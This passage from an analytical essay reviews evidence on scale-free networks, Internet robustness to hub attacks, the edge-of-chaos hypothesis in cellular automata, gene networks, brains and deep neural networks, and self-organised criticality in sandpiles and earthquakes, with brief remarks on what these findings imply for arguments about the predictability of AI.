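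4. Compare rivals. Fit a log-normal and other curves to the same nodes, and compare how probable each curve makes the data. A further test establishes whether the difference is too small to count.

The fourth step is necessary because passing the third shows only that the data could not rule out a power law, and a small data set can rarely rule out anything. The comparison slightly favours the power law, since it uses only the nodes above a cutoff chosen to suit that law.

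### Broido and Clauset's networks

In the preprint *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Broido and Clauset applied the procedure to 927 data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Many of these contain more than one list of degrees. In a network of web pages, for instance, one can count the links into a page, the links out of it, or both. Broido and Clauset split each data set into simple graphs and graded it by how many of those graphs passed. The 2019 journal version covers 928 data sets, and most of its percentages differ from those in the preprint.

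| Category | Requirement | Preprint, 2018 | Published, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 43% | 49% |
| Super-Weak | In at least half the graphs, no rival beats the power law | 52% | 46% |
| Weakest | In at least half the graphs, the test cannot reject the power law | 33% | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 nodes above the cutoff | 24% | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with α between 2 and 3 in at least half the graphs | 11% | 10% |
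| Strongest | As Strong in at least 90% of graphs, and no rival beats the power law in at least 95% | 4% | 4% |

The categories overlap, so the percentages don't add up to 100. The preprint's headline figure of 4% stayed the same in the published version, but its 52% became 46%. The preprint's abstract describes the 52% as the share with the "weakest-possible evidence", which is easy to misread because a network can count as Super-Weak, the category in question, even if the power law fits badly, provided that the alternative distributions fit no better. The revision affected social networks most, raising the share of them with no evidence of scale-free structure from 19% to 50%. That is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one of these percentages.

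The log-normal fit better than the power law in 48% of the published data sets and worse in 12%. The other 40% of comparisons were inconclusive. Broido and Clauset stress that the log-normal did at least as well in 88% of data sets, but the power law did at least as well in 52%. The exponential fit better than the power law in 41% of data sets and worse in 33%. This result is more damaging to the case for power laws, because an exponential has a thin tail and leaves almost no room for large hubs.

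Results differed widely between domains. Among technological networks, 28% were Strong, but no social network was. Most road networks and all three airport networks showed no evidence of scale-free structure.

Broido and Clauset also checked the implication about variance without fitting any curve. If most networks had exponents between 2 and 3, the ratio of the average squared degree to the square of the average degree should rise steeply with network size. They found no such general trend, and networks with a few hundred nodes often had higher ratios than networks thousands of times larger. This evidence against the universal claim does not depend on the choice of cutoff.

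### The replies

One reply is that Broido and Clauset tested for a pure power law, which nobody should have expected. In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) point out that noise and mixed causes will disturb any real power law, much as friction disturbs Newton's laws on Earth. Even preferential attachment does not produce a pure power law. If each new node brings one link, the exact share of nodes with degree k is 4/(k(k+1)(k+2)), which is 24% below the pure law 4/k³ at degree 10 and 3% below it at degree 100. The cutoff in Clauset's method removes some of this deviation, but not all of it.

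Voitalov and colleagues therefore use a wider definition, which statisticians call regular variation. The share of nodes with more than k links must equal k^(−(α−1)) multiplied by a slowly varying factor ℓ(k), meaning that ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches 1 for any fixed t as k grows. They estimated the exponent α for 115 networks using three methods, and counted a network as power-law if all three estimates were below 5. Of the undirected networks, 49% qualified. Of the directed networks, 24% qualified for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82% for at least one.

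The wider definition is mathematically sound, but Voitalov and colleagues show that no statistical test can decide whether a finite network meets it, because the definition concerns only what happens as degrees grow without limit. They also admit that the boundary of 5 is arbitrary. A network with an exponent between 3 and 5 has a finite variance, so it can count as scale-free while lacking the properties that made scale-free networks famous.

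Van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, then criticized the test itself. They imagine that every network has two layers, only one of which is scale-free. Every network then counts as scale-free if at least half its layers must qualify, but none does if more than half must. The point is correct, but Broido and Clauset had partly addressed it by also letting a data set qualify if any one of its graphs did. Under this rule, the share in the top category rose to only 18%.

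Their objection about network size is more serious. Van der Hoorn and colleagues grew artificial networks by preferential attachment, with a true exponent of 2.1, and ran the test on them. In networks of fewer than about 10,000 nodes, the test tended to estimate the exponent badly and wrongly reject the power law. By their reading of Broido and Clauset's data, about 70% of the networks are smaller than that. Many rejections may therefore mean only that the network was too small for the test to be reliable. This weakens the case that scale-free networks are rare, without showing that they are common.

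Sormunen and colleagues tested both methods on data from distributions they had chosen. They first discarded part of the data at random, to mimic a network that researchers have only partly observed. Clauset's method wrongly rejected a large fraction of the true power laws. Voitalov's method identified them but did not reliably exclude log-normals. Broido and Clauset's figures are therefore probably too low, and those of Voitalov and colleagues too high.

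Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, tried to account for the effect of network size when testing for power laws. No node in a finite network can have more links than there are other nodes, so even a perfect power law must break off at high degrees. If size is the only cause of the break, it should occur at predictably lower degrees in smaller samples. In their formula, P(k, N) = k^(−γ) f(kN^d), P is the share of nodes with degree k or more in a network of N nodes, γ is α − 1, and d is negative. They drew random samples containing a quarter, half and three quarters of each network's nodes, and checked whether the curves for all sizes coincided after rescaling.

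Serafino and colleagues also left out near-duplicates, which matter a good deal in this dispute. Fungal growth networks make up 28% of Broido and Clauset's collection, and every one was classified as Not Scale Free. Without them, the Super-Weak share rises from 46% to 65%, though the Strongest share reaches only 5%. Of the 185 networks that Serafino and colleagues kept, 27% were strongly scale-free, 23% weakly and 50% not at all. Their test correctly identified simulated preferential-attachment networks, but it could not distinguish sufficiently broad log-normals from power laws.

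Serafino and colleagues conclude that many networks are inherently scale-free, while Broido and Clauset conclude that such networks are rare. Yet both studies found no sign of the pattern in about half of their networks. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, argues that disputes of this sort persist mainly because researchers differ in their methods, models and interpretations, and much less because of new data. That seems true of this dispute. The two studies' results also agree fairly well by domain. In Serafino and colleagues' results, 83% of infrastructure networks and 69% of social networks were not scale-free, compared with 23% of computer networks.

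Reporting only the exponent is also a problem, because the estimate can depend on how the fitting procedure handles ties. Since degrees are whole numbers, many nodes may share the degree at which the cutoff falls. Some versions of the procedure can keep some of these tied nodes and discard the rest, and the estimated exponent changes with the number kept. Wang fitted 3,440 lists of degrees from Broido and Clauset's collection. In 9.9% of them, shifting the cutoff from one end of the tie to the other moved the exponent across the boundary between finite and infinite variance. Giving each graph equal weight lowers this to 8.2%.

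Broido and Clauset's version never splits a tie, so Wang's result doesn't overturn their classification. But the two versions put the exponent on opposite sides of the boundary for infinite variance in 10.6% of cases. In one collaboration network of physicists, Wang estimated α at about 7 from 58 nodes, and at about 4 after restricting the search to larger groups of nodes. So for perhaps one network in ten, a technical choice that most readers would never notice determines whether the variance is classed as infinite.

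### Would attacks on hubs disable the Internet?

If a scale-free network survives random failures because its hubs hold it together, an attacker who removes the hubs should break it apart. Albert, Jeong and Barabási drew this conclusion about the Internet in *Nature* in 2000. Physics World's *Strength is weakness on the Internet* reported it at the time and warned of enormous consequences for business. The prediction was good by Meehl's standard because it specified a weakness in a system that engineers could inspect.

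Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) examined the Internet's physical network in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*. They began with Abilene, an American academic network whose operators published exact details of every link and every router (a machine that forwards data). Its core was a sparse mesh of fast long-distance links between 11 cities, with no hubs. Routers with very many links existed only at the edge, where they gathered traffic from local users. Doyle and colleagues report the same pattern in other academic networks and in those of commercial providers.

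A router can process only so much data per second, so it can serve many slow links or a few fast ones. Long links are expensive, so operators merge local traffic before sending it across the country. The busiest routers therefore have few links, and losing a router with many links affects only nearby users.

Doyle and colleagues built several toy networks with the same power-law list of degrees to show that degrees alone do not determine a network's structure or performance. One had its hubs at the centre, as the scale-free account required, and another imitated Abilene. With realistic routers, the first could carry about 4.9 billion bits per second and the second about 576 billion.

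They also measured how strongly high-degree nodes link to one another, on a scale where the most hub-centred wiring scores 1. A network typical of preferential attachment scored 0.61 and the Abilene-like one 0.34. Random growth almost never produces a score that low. A physicist who generates random networks with the right degrees will therefore almost never get one that resembles the real Internet, whose wiring engineers chose for performance.

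This refutes the prediction for the physical network of routers. Doyle and colleagues also doubt that router degrees follow a power law, but their argument doesn't depend on this. Other maps of the Internet do look scale-free. In Broido and Clauset's collection, about half of the maps of autonomous systems, which show how separate organisations' networks connect, reached the Strong category. But an attacker would need to know which machines carry the traffic, and a count of links does not reveal that. Even so, *Towards attack tolerant networks* still presented the original claim as an established result 18 years later.

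### What survives

Barabási and Albert's universal claim is false. Road networks and many social and biological networks do not follow a power law under any of the tests that researchers have tried on large collections. Many network scientists now defend a different claim, that some networks would approach a power law if they kept growing in the same way forever. Holme suggests using separate terms for the statistical pattern in a finite network and the ideal that emerges in the infinite limit. That would end some of the dispute, but to test a claim about the infinite limit, researchers would have to work out how the network grew, and many networks have no record of that.

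Preferential attachment is still a credible mechanism for some networks. Broido and Clauset accept that there is strong evidence for it in scientific citations, where a much-cited paper tends to gain further citations. The claim that it explains networks in general failed because the pattern it was meant to explain turned out not to be universal.

The most useful finding that survives the dispute is that degrees in many networks are very unequal. This inequality lowers the epidemic threshold whether or not the degrees follow a power law. The log-normal from the earlier example has an average degree of about 7.4 and an average squared degree of about 3,000, which puts its threshold near 0.0025, lower than the 0.01 for the power law with a maximum degree of 10,000. Health officials deciding whether to vaccinate the best-connected people first can use this finding even if statisticians still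 disagree about the shape of the tail.

The router study matters more than the percentages for the complexity argument about AI. The theorem about hubs was correct, but its conclusion did not hold for the Internet because it described networks that grow at random, and engineers had chosen a very untypical network. Training also selects untypical settings of a model's parameters, so theorems about typical complex systems may be misleading about AI for the same reason.

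## The edge of chaos, from cellular automata to brains and neural networks

Natural selection and AI training both pick out untypical systems, and the edge-of-chaos hypothesis is one account of which ones. According to the hypothesis, systems compute and adapt best at the boundary between ordered and chaotic behaviour, and selection moves them towards it. A small disturbance dies out in an ordered system but spreads to most of a chaotic one. The hypothesis began with simple computer models in the 1980s, and researchers have since applied it to genes, brains and artificial neural networks, so it is a good test of whether a principle of complexity science can hold across domains.

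### Cellular automata and Langton's lambda

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once by the same fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a table with eight entries specifies the whole rule.

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
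|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule: the cell takes the commonest of the three values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference rule: the cell becomes 1 if its neighbours differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The computer scientist Christopher Langton wanted a single number to roughly indicate how such a system behaves. For automata with two states, this number, λ, is the share of entries in the table that are 1. Both rules above have four 1s among eight entries, so λ is 0.5. With more than two states, one state counts as "quiescent", and λ is the share of entries that give any other state.

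The two rules behave very differently despite having the same λ. The majority rule erases a lone 1 among 0s in one step, and the row soon settles into fixed blocks. The difference rule turns a lone 1 into two, and the disturbance spreads by one cell per step in each direction. Langton meant λ to describe the average behaviour of many rules, in automata with more states or larger neighbourhoods, and did not expect it to work well for such small tables.

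In *Computation at the edge of chaos* (1990), Langton sampled random rules at each value of λ. At low values, the typical automaton soon settled into a fixed pattern. As λ rose, the typical automaton first fell into repeating cycles, then produced complicated, long-lived patterns and took a long time to settle, and finally looked random. Langton compared the shift from order to disorder with the melting of a solid, and called the λ at which this happens the critical value. He reasoned that computation requires storing and transmitting information, over long times and distances if the computation is complicated. He therefore expected rules that can do this to be most common near the critical value.

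### Packard's experiment and its re-examination

Langton's samples showed how rules behave but did not measure how well they compute. The physicist Norman Packard had tried to measure that in *Adaptation Toward the Edge of Chaos* (1988), where he coined the phrase "edge of chaos". He gave cellular automata the task of deciding whether a row contains more 1s than 0s. The row should end as all 1s if 1s are the majority, and as all 0s otherwise.

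An ordinary computer can do the task by counting, but it is hard for an automaton because each cell responds only to nearby cells, while the answer depends on the whole row. Packard let each cell respond to three neighbours on each side. The obvious rule, which gives each cell the majority value among itself and those six neighbours, fails completely. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das explain in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* that this rule produces blocks of 0s beside blocks of 1s, and neither kind can displace the other.

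Seven cells can form 128 patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, too many to search one by one. Packard used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection by keeping the best rules in a population, then recombining and mutating them. After 100 generations, the rules had clustered around the two critical values of λ. Packard concluded that evolution tends to select rules near the transition to chaos when the task requires computation.

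There are two critical values because swapping 0s and 1s throughout an automaton changes λ to 1 − λ but leaves the behaviour otherwise the same. By this symmetry, the two values should add up to 1. The published estimates, about 0.23 and 0.83, add up to 1.06, so they must be rough.

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran an experiment similar to Packard's. They could not obtain all of his settings, so they chose reasonable values for the rest. Their procedure had five steps.

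1. Create 100 random rules, spread evenly over the range of λ from 0 to 1.
2. Run every rule on 300 random rows of 149 cells, half of which have more 1s than 0s. A rule's score is the average share of cells that end with the correct value.
3. Copy the 50 best rules unchanged into the next generation.
4. Make 50 new rules by joining part of one rule's table to part of another's and flipping about four entries at random.
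5. Return to step 2, and stop after 100 generations.

In 30 runs of this procedure, no rules remained near the critical values. They clustered around λ = 0.43 and λ = 0.57, much closer to the middle of the range, and the best rules scored between 0.93 and 0.95.

The symmetry of the task explains why good rules have λ near one half. Suppose a rule has more 0s than 1s in its table. On some rows of cells with a slight majority of 1s, it will reduce the number of 1s and may produce a row with a majority of 0s. If the rule handles that new row correctly, it will turn every cell to 0, which is the wrong answer for the original row. A rule with too many 1s makes the opposite mistake. This argument is informal, but it implies that errors become more common as λ moves away from one half in either direction.

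A rule that the mathematicians Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed for another purpose supports this. Under their rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its first and third neighbours, to the left if it holds 0 and to the right if it holds 1. The rule's λ is exactly 0.5, and it scored about 0.98, better than any rule that evolved. It is not chaotic, even though λ = 0.5 lies in the middle of the chaotic region by Packard's measurements.

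Chance also pulls the population towards the middle. When a table's 128 entries are filled at random, λ has a standard deviation of √(0.25/128), or about 0.044, so roughly 95% of all possible rules lie between 0.41 and 0.59. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced selection with random survival, most of the population drifted to around one half within ten generations. A cluster there is therefore weak evidence that selection favours those rules. The symmetry argument is stronger evidence, because it explains why rules far from the middle perform worse.

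Selection did split the population's single peak into two. In every run, the algorithm found a shortcut. The rule turned the row to 0s unless it contained a large enough block of 1s, in which case it enlarged the block. Some runs found the same shortcut with 0s and 1s exchanged. Such a rule is less likely to create a misleading block by accident if its table contains more of one value than the other, so λ moved a little away from one half. The shortcut was tuned to rows of 149 cells. On rows of 599 or 999 cells, one of the best evolved rules made many more mistakes, because large blocks of the minority value are more common in longer rows.

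It is not clear why Packard's result differed. His algorithm regularly added new random rules and used a much higher mutation rate, which may have kept the population from converging. He did not report the scores of the rules in his two clusters, so those rules may not have performed especially well. Mitchell and colleagues tried a method similar to his for keeping the population diverse, but it barely changed their result.

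The re-examination removed the main experimental support for the hypothesis in cellular automata. It also refuted the strong version, that any rule performing a complicated computation must have λ near a critical value. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that computing ability might still be related to a transition between order and chaos, but thought that nobody had defined "ability" or "edge" precisely enough to test this. A rule that can run any program from a specially prepared starting row may do badly at a particular task from ordinary starting rows. Automata that look chaotic can also contain organised moving patterns, which Hanson and Crutchfield had developed filters to reveal.

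Later work on the majority task also weakens the case for λ. No single two-state rule with a fixed neighbourhood can do the task perfectly for rows of every length, but Fukś found that two elementary rules can do it if one runs after the other. One of them is the majority rule in the table above, and both have λ = 0.5.

### Kauffman's networks and the number of cell types

A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same body have essentially the same genes. The biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod suggested how they can still differ. If genes A and B switch each other off, the pair has two stable states, one with only A on and one with only B on. In 1969 Stuart Kauffman extended this idea to networks of N genes, each either on or off and controlled by K others. He knew almost nothing about which real genes control which, so he chose the connections and the rules at random.

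Such a network has a finite number of states and follows fixed rules, so it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever. Researchers call such a cycle, or a single state that never changes, an attractor. Kauffman proposed that each attractor corresponds to a type of cell.

In 1986 the physicists Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau calculated where the edge of chaos lies in these networks. If each entry in a gene's rule is "on" with probability p, flipping one of the gene's inputs switches it to another entry, whose value differs from the old one's with probability 2p(1 − p). Each gene controls K others on average, so flipping one gene changes about 2Kp(1 − p) genes at the next step. Disturbances die out if this number is below 1 and spread if it is above 1. With p = 0.5, the boundary is at K = 2.

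Kauffman's simulations of networks with K = 2 suggested that the number of attractors grows as the square root of N, and he found a similar relation between the number of cell types in an organism and the amount of DNA in each cell. This was an excellent prediction by Meehl's standard, because a specific quantity had to follow a specific curve across organisms as different as sponges and humans.

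The calculation behind it was wrong. To count attractors, researchers had started each network from a few hundred random states and recorded where it ended up. This misses attractors that very few states lead to. In *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, Samuelsson and Troein (2003) proved that the average number of attractors grows faster than any power of N. They counted cycles of each length separately and found that the average number grows as N^(1/3) for lengths 2 and 3, as N for length 5, and as N³ for length 7. The power keeps rising with the length, so the total outgrows any fixed power. When they started simulated networks from only 100 states, they obtained the old square-root curve almost exactly.

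For the simpler case of K = 1, Fink and Sheldon (2023) proved in *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential* that the average number of attractors grows as (2/√e)^N, or about 1.21^N, which is about 10⁸⁴ attractors for 1,000 genes. A few unusual networks account for most of this average. Fink and Sheldon only conjecture that growth is also exponential for K = 2, but what has been proved for K = 2 is enough to rule out a square-root law for the model Kauffman originally described.

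*Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types* (Bornholdt and Kauffman, 2019) defends a revised version. Genes in real cells don't all update at the same instant, and chemical noise disturbs them. The paper cites two studies from 2005 in which the square root returned once the model allowed for noise or uneven timing. For example, if two genes that switch each other off are both off and always update together, they both switch on, then both switch off, and so on forever. If one updates first, this cycle disappears and only the two stable states remain. Many of the extra attractors may likewise exist only because the model updates every gene at once.

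That is a reasonable defence of the model, but the evidence for the square-root law is still weak. Bornholdt and Kauffman note that the number of regulatory genes grows roughly as the total number of genes to the power 1.26, so they predict that cell types grow as the amount of DNA to the power 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63. The observed power is 0.88, which they call "comparable". But if one organism has 1,000 times as much DNA as another, a power of 0.63 implies 78 times as many cell types, and a power of 0.88 implies 437 times as many.

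They also find it remarkable that the theory gives 285 human cell types, the square root of 81,000 genes. But the 81,000 includes all functional genes, while their prediction of 0.63 covers only regulatory ones. Fewer regulatory genes would imply fewer cell types. The theory deserves little credit for coming close, because it allows this much choice after the data are known.

### Are real gene networks near the edge?

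Even if Kauffman was wrong about the number of attractors, he might still be right that evolution keeps cells near the boundary. Biologists have now worked out the wiring and rules of many small gene networks, so researchers can test this directly.

In *Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks* (2018), Daniels, Kim and colleagues, including Kauffman, examined 66 published models of processes such as cell division and cell death. For each model, they calculated the average sensitivity, which is the average number of genes that change at the next step after one gene flips. The values clustered around 1, as the hypothesis predicts.

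Derrida and Pomeau's formula for random networks does not predict this. Random networks with the same number of connections and the same overall share of "on" entries were much more chaotic than the models of real cells. Daniels and colleagues attribute the difference partly to canalizing rules, in which one input can determine the output regardless of the others. These rules are very common in the cell models but rare in random networks. Genes with many inputs also tended to have more one-sided rules, which made those genes less sensitive.

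Park, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos*, reached the opposite conclusion from 72 models in the same database. They point out that many of these models contain source nodes, which represent conditions outside the network, such as the presence of a hormone. Nothing inside the model controls a source node, so once flipped it stays flipped, which alone adds at least 1 to the count of changes.

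For example, suppose a network has ten nodes, and flipping any one of them changes 0.7 other nodes on average at the next step. If three of the ten are source nodes, flipping one of those changes 1.7 nodes on average, because the source node itself also stays changed. The average over all ten is then (7 × 0.7 + 3 × 1.7)/10 = 1.0, so the network looks exactly critical even though disturbances to its seven internal nodes die out.

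All but nine of the 72 models had source nodes. When Park and colleagues disturbed only the non-source nodes, most models moved into the ordered range. In a model of gut bacteria, the average number of changes fell from about 1 to 0.39. The review *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2025) accepts that most models look more ordered once researchers treat source nodes properly.

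Park and colleagues also followed the disturbances for much longer. In a model of cell division in the plant *Arabidopsis*, flipping one gene changes more than 1.2 others on average at first, which looks chaotic. But the model has only one cycle and always returns to it, a few steps ahead or behind. When they disturbed only nodes other than source nodes and compared each gene's long-run average activity with and without the disturbance, the disturbance grew in only two of the 72 models. So an observer who can't tell which genes will be on at a given moment might still reliably predict what the cell will end up doing.

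Neither survey settles whether whole cells are critical, because the models cover separate modules. Park and colleagues suggest that these modules could be ordered individually but critical when connected. Muñoz's review, *Colloquium* (2017), describes several studies that placed the full gene networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* close to criticality. At least one of these studies used measured wiring but random rules, which is a serious weakness because the rules mattered so much in Daniels and colleagues' results. Bornholdt and Kauffman cite a more direct experiment, in which researchers deleted 1,200 yeast genes one at a time. From the number of other genes affected, they estimated a sensitivity of 0.89, which is slightly on the ordered side. On this evidence, cells are probably not chaotic, but many of their parts seem to be more stable than the hypothesis requires.

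### The critical brain

Neuroscientists have their own version of the hypothesis. In *Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits* (2003), John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded spontaneous electrical activity in slices of rat cortex with a grid of electrodes. The activity spread from one electrode to others in bursts, which they called avalanches. The frequency of avalanches of size s fell roughly as s^(−3/2).

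That exponent has a theoretical basis. Suppose each active neuron activates σ others on average. If σ is below 1, the average avalanche size is finite, as with the compounding errors in Ellen's argument. At σ = 1 the average is infinite, and in the standard model of such a cascade the sizes follow a power law with exponent −3/2. Beggs and Plenz also estimated σ from their recordings and found it close to 1. Two separate measurements therefore agreed with the same model, which was better evidence than a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

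In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2017), Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe simulated networks of neurons away from any critical point and still found power laws. They then replaced the neurons with random units that did not influence one another, and found the same statistics. When a shared signal makes many such units more active at once, their activity can look like an avalanche. A power law in avalanche sizes therefore can't establish on its own that a brain is critical.

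Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew responded to the sceptics in *Is criticality a unified setpoint of brain function?* (2025). They analysed 140 data sets published between 2003 and 2024 and concluded that a long-running disagreement came from a choice of method unrelated to what the brain is doing. They propose that healthy brains regulate themselves to stay near criticality, much as the body regulates its temperature. Pooling studies can show that their measurements are consistent, but not whether criticality or a shared signal produced them, so it does not fully answer Touboul and Destexhe.

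Experiments that change the supposed distance from the boundary are more convincing. Shew, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Neuronal Avalanches Imply Maximum Dynamic Range in Cortical Networks at Criticality*, used drugs to make slices of rat cortex more or less excitable. The slices responded distinctly to the widest range of stimulus strengths when their avalanches were closest to the predicted power law. This supports the claim that criticality would be useful to a brain, but it is weaker evidence that living brains stay near criticality, since the tissue was in a dish and the drugs set its excitability.

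### Signals in deep networks

The edge of chaos has been most useful in artificial neural networks. A deep network passes its input through many layers of units. Before training, engineers set the network's weights, which determine how strongly units affect one another, to random values. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Ben Poole and colleagues calculated what such a network does to two slightly different inputs.

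Each unit adds up the weighted outputs of the layer below and passes the sum h through a fixed curve φ. Suppose the layer below has n units and the weights have variance σ²/n. The curve multiplies a small difference between the two inputs by its slope, φ′(h), and the weights then multiply the average squared difference by σ². In a very wide network, each layer therefore multiplies the squared difference by

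χ = σ² × the average of φ′(h)².

If χ is below 1, different inputs become more alike with each layer until they are indistinguishable. If χ is above 1, small differences grow. With the S-shaped curves that Poole and colleagues studied, even very similar inputs then end up looking unrelated, which is the network's form of chaos. The boundary is at χ = 1, and an engineer can calculate it before building the network.

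Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues worked out the consequences for training in *Deep Information Propagation* (2017). Training sends corrections backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies their average squared size by the same χ. If χ is 0.9, the average squared size shrinks by a factor of nearly 40,000 over 100 layers, so the early layers learn almost nothing. If χ is 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold, and training becomes unstable.

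Schoenholz and colleagues therefore predicted how deep a trainable network could be. In the ordered range, differences shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) every −1/ln χ layers, which is 9.5 layers if χ is 0.9 and about 100 if χ is 0.99. They expected training to fail in networks much deeper than this. They then trained many networks on images, varying the depth and σ, and training succeeded or failed largely where they had predicted. They also predicted that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, would remove the critical point and limit how deep a trainable network could be, however carefully engineers chose the weights.

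The calculation is short for the rectified linear unit, a popular kind that outputs zero if its sum is negative and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Its slope is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, so χ = σ²/2, and the boundary is at σ² = 2. Kaiming He and colleagues had already recommended this value in 2015 because it keeps signals the same size from layer to layer. In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues extended the theory to networks that process images and used it to train one with 10,000 layers, without the extra connections that engineers normally add to make deep networks trainable. Those connections make the exact choice of starting weights less important.

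The phrase has also been applied to training data. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the output of elementary cellular automata, with a separate model for each rule. One was rule 110, which can in principle run any program, so in general nobody can find its outcome without running it step by step. They then retrained only the input and output layers of each model and tested it on puzzles with moving shapes and on predicting chess moves. Models trained on complicated patterns generally did better than those trained on simple ones, but models trained on some of the chaotic rules did poorly on the harder puzzles and on chess.

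Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a "sweet spot" at the edge of chaos. A simpler explanation is that a model learns little from data that are trivial or look like noise, which would be true whether or not there is a boundary between two kinds of behaviour. Zhang and colleagues did not calculate where such a boundary lies or predict in advance which rules would be best. They also cite Mitchell and colleagues as having found that rules near the edge of chaos are better at complex tasks, but Mitchell and colleagues had found the opposite, thirty years earlier, for the task they tested.

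### Why the results differ

The hypothesis did best where researchers derived the boundary from equations for the system they were studying. Langton's λ summarized a rule table, and its critical values came from averages over rules that often behaved very differently. Derrida and Pomeau derived an equation for Kauffman's networks, but it described random networks, and real gene networks have different rules and many more source nodes. In brains, researchers mostly infer the boundary from statistics that other processes can also produce. In artificial neural networks, Poole and Schoenholz could calculate the boundary from quantities that engineers choose, then test the prediction by changing those quantities.

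Unlike cells and the Internet, deep networks are random at the start of training. An engineer draws the weights from a known distribution, so a theorem about typical random networks applies to them almost exactly. Training then changes the weights, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the result. Researchers can therefore use the theory to predict whether a network will be able to learn, but not which goals it will acquire.

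Its success still counts against one step of the complexity argument, the claim that complex systems resist prediction and control. These networks can have millions of interacting parts and be chaotic in a precise sense, yet engineers can move them across the boundary by changing one number and can predict what will happen.

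## Earthquakes and weather: two claims that prediction is limited

Seismologists have inferred a limit on prediction from the critical state of the earth's crust, and meteorologists have inferred one from the chaotic behavior of the atmosphere. The complexity argument about AI has the same form. The claims about earthquakes and weather date from the last century, so forecasters have had time to test them. Unlike engineers working with a neural network, however, seismologists and meteorologists can't choose the starting state of the systems they study.

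### The sandpile model

Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published the sandpile model in 1987. The pile is a square grid, and each square holds some number of grains. The usual version of the model has four steps.

1. Drop a grain on a square chosen at random.
2. If a square holds four or more grains, it topples, and one grain moves to each of its four neighbours. Grains that cross the edge of the grid leave the pile.
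3. Repeat step 2 until every square holds three grains or fewer. The number of topplings is the size of the avalanche.
4. Return to step 1.

Suppose a grid of three squares by three has three grains on every square, and another grain lands on the middle one. The middle square topples and raises its four neighbours to four grains each. When they topple, the middle square is back to four grains and each corner reaches five. The middle and the corners then topple too, and the pile comes to rest after ten topplings, having lost 12 of its 28 grains. If the next grain also lands in the middle, no square topples.

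Iron reaches its critical point only if someone sets the temperature correctly, but the sandpile reaches a critical state on its own. While the squares are mostly empty, few grains leave and the pile grows. Once the grid is nearly full, avalanches carry grains over the edge about as fast as they arrive. Bak and his colleagues called this self-organised criticality. In their simulations, the frequency of avalanches followed a power law in their size, up to a limit set by the size of the grid.

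The average avalanche must also grow with the grid, because each grain moves randomly from square to square until it reaches an edge. A random walk takes about four times as many steps to cover twice the distance, so doubling the grid's width roughly quadruples the average number of topplings per grain.

Real piles gave mixed results. Nagel's sand tended to alternate between rest and large collapses. In 1990 Glen Held and colleagues at IBM dropped grains one at a time onto a pile resting on a balance. Small piles had avalanches of many sizes, as the model predicts, but large piles built up and collapsed in cycles. In 1996 Vidar Frette and colleagues tried rice. Avalanche sizes followed a power law in piles of long grains, but piles of rounder grains had avalanches of a typical size. The model leaves out momentum, and long grains build up less of it because they rub against one another more.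 Whether a real pile is critical can therefore depend on the shape of its grains.

### From sandpiles to earthquakes

Earthquakes seemed a promising case because their sizes do follow a power law over a wide range. In most large regions, earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 7 or more. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the number of earthquakes that release at least energy E falls roughly as E^(−2/3). Bak and Tang proposed in 1989 that the Earth's crust is a self-organised critical system, in which the slow movement of the plates adds stress much as falling grains add height to a sandpile.

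In *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997), Robert Geller, David Jackson, Yan Kagan and Francesco Mulargia defined a prediction as a statement of the time, place and magnitude of a single earthquake, within narrow limits and with few false alarms. They argued that if the crust is critical, any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details of the stress and the rock throughout a large volume, which nobody can measure.

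As with avalanches in the brain, a power law is not enough to show that the crust is critical, which weakens this argument. A region with many faults of different lengths could follow the same law even if each fault had its own typical earthquake size.

A critical system can also still give warnings. Anyone who knows the number of grains on every square of the model sandpile can calculate exactly what the next grain will do, and can see that a nearly full region is more dangerous than one that has just emptied. In 1994 Shannon Pepke and Jean Carlson studied several self-organising models of earthquake faults. In all of them, the pattern of small events carried some information about later large ones.

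Chaos does not supply the missing step either. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by the research group AI Impacts, notes that the slow flow of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic. But errors in tracking that flow would probably take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably, so they would not prevent a forecast for next year. The page attributes the difficulty of predicting earthquakes to two other causes: conditions inside a fault are hard to measure, and the slow build-up of stress ends in rock breaking very quickly. If so, the limit depends partly on instruments, and better ones might reduce it.

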